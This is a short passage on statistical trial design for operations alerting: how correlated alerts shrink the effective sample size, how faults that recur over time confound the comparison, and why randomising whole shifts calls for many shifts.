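With four alerts per fault and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so the 167 alerts in a group carry as much information as about 67 independent ones.

Faults can also be related over time. If the same disk fails on Monday in the immediate group and on Thursday in the waiting group, the engineer already knows where to look by then. Counting only each fault's first occurrence avoids the most obvious cases. The team could instead assign whole shifts at random, so that an engineer works under one arrangement at a time. But alerts within a shift share an engineer and the state of the system, so the trial would need many shifts, not just many alerts.
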